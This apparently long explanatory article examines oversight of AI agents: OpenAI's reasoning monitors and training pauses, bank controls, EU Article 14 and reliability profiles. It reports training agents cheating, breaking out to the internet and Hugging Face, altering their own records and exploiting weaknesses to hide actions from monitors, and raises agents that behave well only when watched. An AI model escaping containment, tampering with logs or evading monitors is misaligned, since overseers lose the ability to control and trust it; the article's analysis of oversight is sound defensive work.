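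The company also extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write before acting. An automatic monitor now reads this reasoning along with the agent's actions, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security breach and staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. Under this rule, staff would have been expected to pause the work by about 13:03 on 19 July, well before the agents read the passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

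OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. But the system will work less well if future models write down less of their plans. It also can't help much if staff see the alert and decide, as they did in June, that the behaviour is part of the test.

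On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. California claims that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before anyone stepped in. If so, staff missed their own deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, its second pause in three months. By November, the release of a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain, according to Inc. Russia (2026), though OpenAI hadn't confirmed any link to the security incidents.

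OpenAI ended its September pause in training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, while California says it lasted five. They are probably counting from different dates, since the agent got out on 20 September and OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September.

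Before resuming, OpenAI barred internet access during training, improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs, and had teams of agents try to escape. Some of these agents reached the internet and found ways to communicate with one another, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a fairly weak assurance, because the agents in July kept working at difficult routes for days.

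OpenAI also decided for itself that it had done enough to resume. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses from an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its products' safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

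## Limits that banks, regulators and researchers set

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several American banks examined their own agents and kept using them under tighter limits. This is a middle position between having people approve every action and having them approve none. An agent works alone within set boundaries, which widen as it proves reliable. Banks are setting these boundaries for themselves, while the EU has made human oversight of some AI systems a legal duty. An international group of researchers has proposed a principle for when people should approve actions, and a group working on finance has proposed tests of whether those approvals are meaningful.

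### What US banks changed

According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), several large and mid-sized banks formed teams to study how OpenAI's models had escaped and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses. No bank had suffered such an incident. The article relies mostly on unnamed banking and industry sources, and some of its claims have more support than others:

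| What banks are doing | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting which systems agents can reach, and keeping them away from critical ones | 4 |
| Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent | 4 |
| Giving agents narrower credentials, and isolating test environments from daily operations | 2 |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | 1 |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | 1 |
| Recording which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved | 1 |
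| Testing how to carry on without an agent | 1 |

The measures in the last four rows could be common or rare, because one source may know only a few banks. Three sources said that some of the access controls existed before the attack and that banks have since tested or extended them.

Limits on time and workload cap the damage an agent can do before somebody checks on it. Reuters doesn't give the banks' limits, which could allow an agent to run for ten minutes or ten hours. Narrow credentials are more reliable. Read-only access, for example, would have protected Summer Yue's inbox. Banks are also keeping activity records out of agents' reach, which is sensible because some of OpenAI's agents had altered their own records.

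Shutting down an agent may not stop a script that it started, so the kill switches under review should also identify any processes the agent created. Banks are testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, since a bank that can't manage without an agent will hesitate to switch it off. Other organisations seem less prepared. In early results from a poll by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident (ISACA, *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*).

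All major US banks still use agents, in areas such as payments and wealth management, although one source told Reuters that the attack had a chilling effect on adoption of the latest models. The banks are largely choosing their own limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that in April the federal banking agencies left generative AI and agents out of their guidance on model risk. (Mike Hsu used to be acting head of one of those agencies.) Singapore's financial regulator has published SAFR, a framework in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. But Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR isn't regulatory guidance either.

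### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will have legal force, but it covers only high-risk systems. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists employment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure as examples. AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws can also count as high-risk. Most coding agents fall outside the article because they do work such as translating a program into Rust or correcting a library's fines. The article might cover the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which read job applications and interviewed candidates.

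The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Suppose a bank uses an agent to score loan applications. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the agent can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, such as a sudden rise in refusals in one town;
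- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its scores correctly;
- decide not to use a score, or override or reverse it;
- stop the agent in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

None of this requires anyone to approve each action. The article requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

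The AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, but the duty it imposes is modest. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the problem. Someone can be aware of automation bias and still miss most bad actions. The testers in Anthropic's study who approved the dangerous command might well have agreed that people trust computers too much. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of bad actions a reviewer must catch, though a regulator could argue that a reviewer who misses nearly all of them isn't overseeing the system "effectively".

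The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FEDIL says the delay gives the EU time to finish technical standards and guidelines, and to set up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

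### Autonomy that an agent earns

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a research agenda, not a policy document, so nobody has to follow it. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include Summer Yue and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. The principle on human oversight bases the approval an action needs on its risk and reversibility. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax these requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

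Besides approval, they suggest that a person can watch a run and step in, review actions in batches, or have another AI system help with the checking. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it was on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a Singapore government framework that lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Under this framework, the library's agent could rewrite the fines software in a draft without approval. It would need approval to permanently delete old customer records, and perhaps to edit 400 accounts when it normally edits 20.

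It is hard to decide when to give an agent more freedom. Suppose a library will stop requiring approval for an agent's actions once it is 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad. It would need to check about 3,000 actions and find no bad ones. If the person checking notices only 14% of bad actions, the library would need more than 21,000 checks, because most bad actions would go unnoticed.

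Yue's agent had also worked without problems in her test inbox before she used it on her real one. Reliability on one job is limited evidence of reliability on a larger job with different access, so an agent should prove reliable at each kind of work before getting autonomy in it.

People who relax checks on an agent because of its good record also assume that it will behave the same way afterward. An agent that behaves well only when it expects someone to check its work could earn freedom it shouldn't have. The companion report covers agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised. It leaves out agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, even though a good record is least informative about them.

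### Testing whether approval is real

Hsu and colleagues address part of this problem by asking a bank to state exactly where it claims an agent is reliable. Their proposed Agent Reliability Profile covers how autonomous the agent is, what setting it works in, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. They sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a file has no side effects, writing a draft is fully reversible, sending a message to a customer is hard to undo, and moving money is irreversible.

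Their autonomy scale runs from T0, a tool that only suggests, to T4, an agent that acts without real-time approval, within limits that software enforces. At T2, the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

Hsu and colleagues classify an agent as T3 rather than T2 if the bank's records show that reviewers habitually accept whatever they see, even when approval prompts are switched on. They propose checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what the action will affect. They also suggest that the bank occasionally plant wrong proposals, count how many the reviewers catch, and block the ones they miss before they do any harm.

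The planted errors are the best of these measures. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, as it was for Claude Code's permission prompts, and a reviewer can appear thoughtful by waiting 30 seconds before clicking. But the bank has to plant enough errors, because with only ten, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average would still catch nine or more about 15% of the time.

### An invented payment agent

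Suppose a bank has an agent that repairs failed payments, most of them caused by a wrong account number. The agent looks up the correct details and proposes a change. Once a clerk approves it, the agent updates the bank's internal record, and a separate system sends the money. The bank claims T2 for failed payments by its business customers. The agent may read, analyse, draft and update these records, but it may not send money, contact customers or change anyone's permissions.

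Six months later, the bank compares its approval records:

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed corrections | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Average time to approve | 45 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Edited by the clerk | 6% | 0.2% |
| Rejected by the clerk | 3% | 0.1% |
| Planted errors caught | 44 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The clerk now catches 18% of planted errors, down from 88%. Experience may partly explain why the clerk is faster, and improvements in the agent may explain why there is less to edit, but neither would explain this drop. The agent is now at T3 under the rule that Hsu and colleagues propose, although nobody has changed a setting.

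If 1% of the agent's real corrections are wrong and the clerk catches the same share of those, about two wrong corrections got through in the first month and 98 in the sixth. Mistakes that got through grew about fortyfold while the agent's workload grew sixfold. Reviewing 12,000 corrections as carefully as before would take 150 hours a month, compared with the 13 the clerk now spends.

The bank could pay for those hours, or send the clerk only large payments and cases where the agent is uncertain. It could also accept T3 and test how quickly the clerk can take over when the agent requests help. Hsu and colleagues add that a well-built T4 agent with a tested way of stopping safely may be less risky than a T3 agent whose human backup is inattentive. For this agent, stopping safely might mean that software rejects any correction that sends money to an account the customer has never paid.

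The ban on the agent sending money also protects the bank less than it seems to, because the next system pays whichever account is in the record. Hsu and colleagues warn of the same problem in groups of agents, which can together do things that none could do alone, and recommend testing the whole chain.

If the supplier then replaces the model, the bank has to suspend the profile until it has retested the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent's profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. That conflicts with earning autonomy through a long record. At 2,000 corrections a month, the payment agent would need six weeks to reach 3,000, so a one-month profile would expire first. Banks would probably have to rely more on simulated cases, which they can run quickly after each change.

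The profile is a working draft, and the next step is to try it on real agents. Hsu and colleagues don't yet know which response times or rejection rates indicate careful review, or whether people's responses to planted errors predict how they handle unusual real cases. They also want protections so that employers don't use the tests to punish workers. A bank that runs its own tests has a reason to plant easy errors, so the paper's highest level of assurance requires an outside assessor.

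### Thousands of agents

A common objection to human checkpoints is that they can't keep up with the number of agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands.

Google Cloud's chief operating officer told a security conference that human approval is too slow for much of the defence against attacks by AI agents (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*). That is a good reason to let software block an attack without waiting for approval, but a failed payment can usually wait an hour for a clerk.

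The objection that agents take too many actions for people to check is hard to dispute if people must approve every action. Suppose a bank has 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day. At 20 seconds per action, checking them all would take 139 people working eight hours a day. If people check only irreversible actions, and these make up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's API data, they would have 1,600 to check each day, and 17 people could spend five minutes on each. But with 10,000 agents the bank would need about 170 people, so the Singapore principle only delays the problem unless software takes over more of the checking. Article 14 leaves the choice of measures open. The reliability profile can show that reviewers have fallen behind, but it doesn't reduce their workload.

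The banks' own controls answer the objection best, because software can enforce limits on credentials, access and running time for every agent without asking a person. SAFR applies the same reasoning to individual actions. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that agents in finance increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice. Such limits can fail, as when OpenAI's agents got past the isolation meant to contain them. The limits also don't ensure that a permitted action is correct. The payment agent could stay within all its limits and still enter the wrong account number, so the bank would need to check a sample of its work.

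Controls that cover thousands of agents can also fail for all of them at once. Many banks now have platforms on which employees build their own agents, and BNY reports that 20,000 of its staff are doing so. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate profile for the platform, which would cap what any agent on it can do. If a template on such a platform grants overly broad credentials, every agent that uses it gets the same unwanted access. A bank that examines agents one at a time might miss this, so Hsu and colleagues want testers to attack the platform's limits directly.
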